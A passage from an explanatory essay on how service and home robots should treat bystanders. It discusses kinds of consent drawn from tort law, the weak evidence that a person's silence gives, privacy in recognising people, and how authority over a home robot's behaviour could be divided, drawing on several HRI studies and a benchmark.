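At blind corners, where the robot could not see people from far away, no behaviour was clearly best. Some participants wanted a sign that the robot had noticed them. Others preferred it to keep moving smoothly and were happy to make way. People can therefore step aside willingly or because they are annoyed, and a robot cannot easily distinguish the two.

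The researchers excluded one participant for behaving provocatively towards the robot, but a robot in a real apartment building will meet such people. The study also included no children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Changing lanes does little to reassure someone who cannot see the robot. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of visually impaired people's experiences of service robots, reports that as bystanders they worry mainly about safety and privacy.

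### Guests and dining companions

A study can involve other people and still record only the user's opinion. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six Americans with disabilities to imagine a robot helping them eat at a restaurant with friends, family or colleagues. Participants wanted it to pass dishes, join in a toast when told to and reach for shared food. One participant imagined it moving around another diner to get the curry.

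The people Kashyap and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how the robot should treat their dining companions. Some wanted it to stay in the background, and others wanted it to introduce itself. Kashyap and colleagues did not interview any companions, but they recommend including caregivers and restaurant staff in future work.

In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a robot taught 40 adults some Japanese while a stranger sat two metres away. The robot gave everyone the same exaggerated criticism of their pronunciation and handwriting, however well they had done. It spoke the criticism aloud to half the participants. For the other half, it looked around for the stranger, turned away from that person and showed the criticism on its screen. The second group rated the robot as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, but it is unclear whether they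 felt less embarrassed.

The stranger worked for the researchers and did not rate the robot. A real guest might have been glad not to hear the criticism, or might have found it rude when the robot turned its back. The experiment shows that a robot can help its user by taking account of a bystander, but it does not show whether the bystander benefits.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Whether a guest who drinks his tea without complaint has agreed to the distance the robot keeps from him is a question of consent. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) approaches such questions through tort law, which deals with wrongs against people and their property. It distinguishes five kinds of consent, which the examples in the table apply to the flat in Naples.

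| Kind of consent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | The guest tells the robot to come closer |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but there is good reason to think so | He leans forward to hear his host, and the robot comes closer |
| Presumed | The person has not agreed, but would if asked | The robot brushes past him to reach the owner after a fall |
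| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, so a minor act is allowed even if this person objects | The robot keeps him out of the kitchen while there is broken glass on the floor |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with it unwillingly | He puts up with 50 cm to avoid offending his host |

Reluctant consent can look just like willingness. In one of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, a taxi driver takes a route that brings back a passenger's past trauma, and the passenger says nothing. The driver might have a legal defence, but they think he should notice the reluctance and look for another route. Apparent consent depends on a reasonable belief that the person agrees. A designer who has seen the airport videos has little reason to believe that everyone who makes way for a robot does so willingly.

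A calculation with invented figures shows how little silence reveals. Suppose half the people who pass a robot dislike how close it comes. One in ten of them reacts visibly, by frowning or stepping back, and one in a hundred of the others does the same for unrelated reasons. The chance that a person who shows no reaction dislikes the distance is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48%

Silence has reduced the chance by only two percentage points, from 50%. A visible reaction would raise it to 91%.

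The robot can't learn how many people dislike the distance just by watching more of them. In this example, 5.5% of passers-by react, but the robot would record the same 5.5% if only 16% disliked the distance and 30% of those people reacted. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask a sample of the people who didn't react whether they disliked the distance. Watching the same guest every day doesn't help much either, because a guest who is too polite to object one day will probably be too polite the next.

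### Ways to include people who gave no feedback

A designer can protect strangers with a cautious default, such as the 90th-percentile distance of about 119 cm. The main objection is that the robot could not do its job in small spaces. The delivery robot in *Look Further* is 65 cm wide, and its designers planned for hallways 1.6 m wide. If it had to stay 119 cm from everyone, it could not pass anyone in those hallways and would have to stop. Stopping in people's way was one of the problems at the airport.

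The cautious distance could instead apply only when the robot approaches someone who is sitting or standing still, with a separate rule for passing. A guest who wanted the robot closer could say so. The designer would still have to choose the distance deliberately, because a default learned from ratings, like the prediction for a newcomer in StARS, may not be cautious.

The robot can also respond to a frown or a step back, though such signals are hard to interpret. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that grant permission from those that refuse, withdraw, postpone or attach a condition to it. A diner who says "not yet" when offered more wine may want some in ten minutes, but a program that recorded only approval and disapproval would learn that he didn't want any.

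Mistakes would do less harm if the robot gave a guest more room when they stepped back, but never took silence as a reason to come closer. If the guest had stepped back for some other reason, the robot would stand a little too far away for a while. The robot should drop the adjustment when the guest leaves, because if it only moved outwards it would end up across the room.

Asking people directly avoids much of this guesswork, but Sarathy and colleagues warn that a robot would be a burden if it asked permission for every movement. The airport researchers decided they could not feasibly ask each of the hundreds of passers-by for consent to film, and a cleaning robot in a busy place would have the same difficulty.

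At home, the robot could ask once, from across the room, the first time it served someone. The guest might still say that 50 cm was fine only because his host was listening. He could answer more freely if the robot asked whether he wanted the tea handed to him or left on the table, since neither answer would sound like a complaint. Asking is less useful with people who may not understand the question. In focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), participants doubted whether nursing-home patients could give informed consent to a robot's use of their data.

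If the robot recognised each person, it could remember the guest's answer, but it would have to store personal data about someone who may never have agreed to that. A robot that remembered every visitor's face would also have a record of who came to see the owner's sister. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* lists monitoring bystanders without their consent among the risks of robots, and misuse by domestic abusers among the risks at home.

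A home robot could store less data by working like the robot tutor built by Nilgar and colleagues. The tutor registered its user from 50 paired samples of face and pose, then checked whether anyone else was in the room. It processed the images locally and deleted the user's profile after the lesson. In Naples, the robot could register the owner and her sister, and give everyone else the cautious default without identifying them. It would still have to point a camera at the guest, and he would have to ask it to bring the tea closer on every visit unless he chose to register. The researchers kept no detection logs, so it is unclear how often the tutor mistook one person for another.

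A building or community could also set a standard for all its robots, which would cover people who never give feedback, though whoever sets it could still ignore a minority. According to *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, some places have passed laws limiting robots in public spaces, while Pennsylvania has given delivery robots the same rights as pedestrians. Pedestrians have complained about the safety of robots under such permissive laws. Still, people can read a public rule and campaign against it, which they can't easily do with the distance an owner has taught her robot to keep.

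People who share a space can also help set its rules before a robot arrives. In *Into the Wild*, Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) wanted to put a talking robot in the room where a Scottish charity ran a drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. The staff refused at first. After a demonstration they felt more positive, but asked that the robot go in the lounge, where visitors could choose whether to approach it. The staff also helped choose its task, explaining a bicycle-rental scheme.

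A student services centre cancelled an agreed deployment when its management changed, and the researchers needed several months to win approval again. Such consultation is slow, and newcomers may not accept what their predecessors agreed to. In both places, the researchers describe negotiating with staff and managers, who may not want the same things as visitors.

Robots are now fairly good at following a standard once people have stated it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that controlled a robot in simulated homes. In one set of tests, the robot had to follow a family's customs for the Korean Lunar New Year, such as serving elders before children. The researchers reversed the stated customs in 11 episodes and tested seven leading models on both versions. Models followed the original custom in 57 cases, and in 56 of those they also followed the reversed one. The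 models were therefore mostly following the household's rules rather than manners they had already learned, though the test covered only one family's customs.

Of the six sets of tests, the one involving several people's interests was the hardest for every leading model. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of these episodes, compared with 83.5% overall. The simulator also identified the speaker for the models, which a robot in a real home would have to do itself. For now, a household would do better to state a rule for guests than to rely on the robot to balance everyone's wishes.

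### Who decides at home

The owner in Naples has a good claim to set that rule. She lives in the flat, and she needs the robot close enough to hear it and reach her cup. Kashyap and colleagues recommend that a dining robot prioritise its user. Their participants expected full control over it, which the researchers link to seeing it as an extension of themselves. Letting a companion veto the robot's actions could prevent someone who can't lift a fork from eating.

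Sarathy and colleagues argue that consent to a robot involves more than a user's preferences, and that designers should give more weight to everyone else in the room by thinking of "interactants" instead of "users". Even a robot vacuum cleaner can get in the way of people who don't own it, or record their conversations. A guest who accepts an owner's invitation has agreed to visit her, not to have a robot stop 50 cm from his chair, and he may not have known that she had one.

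Even if the robot is like a part of the owner's body, she has to respect others' space with it, as people do with their own arms. Most people would ask before reaching across a friend's plate. But people also make allowances for disability, so a guest will usually accept that a host who is hard of hearing needs to sit close. A robot with separate settings for each person could come close to the owner and keep its distance from her guest, except when they shared a sofa or it had to reach past one to serve the other.

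For those cases, tort law suggests a way to divide the authority, since it protects an owner against people who enter her land without permission and everyone against unwanted contact. The owner would decide whether the robot runs, which rooms it enters and what it does there, while each person would decide how close it comes to them. This is only an analogy, because a robot that stops 50 cm from someone has not touched them. Sarathy and colleagues also offer the law as a guide to social norms, not as a set of rules for robots.

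The owner's claim is weaker against people who cannot easily leave. The guest can go home, but the sister lives in the flat, and a care worker may have to put up with the robot to keep her job, so their consent counts for less because refusing is hard. The risk of domestic abuse is another reason to limit the owner's authority, since someone who controls a robot could use it to watch or crowd a partner. A designer could guard against this by letting anyone in the room tell the robot to back away from them, and by making sure the owner can't turn this off.
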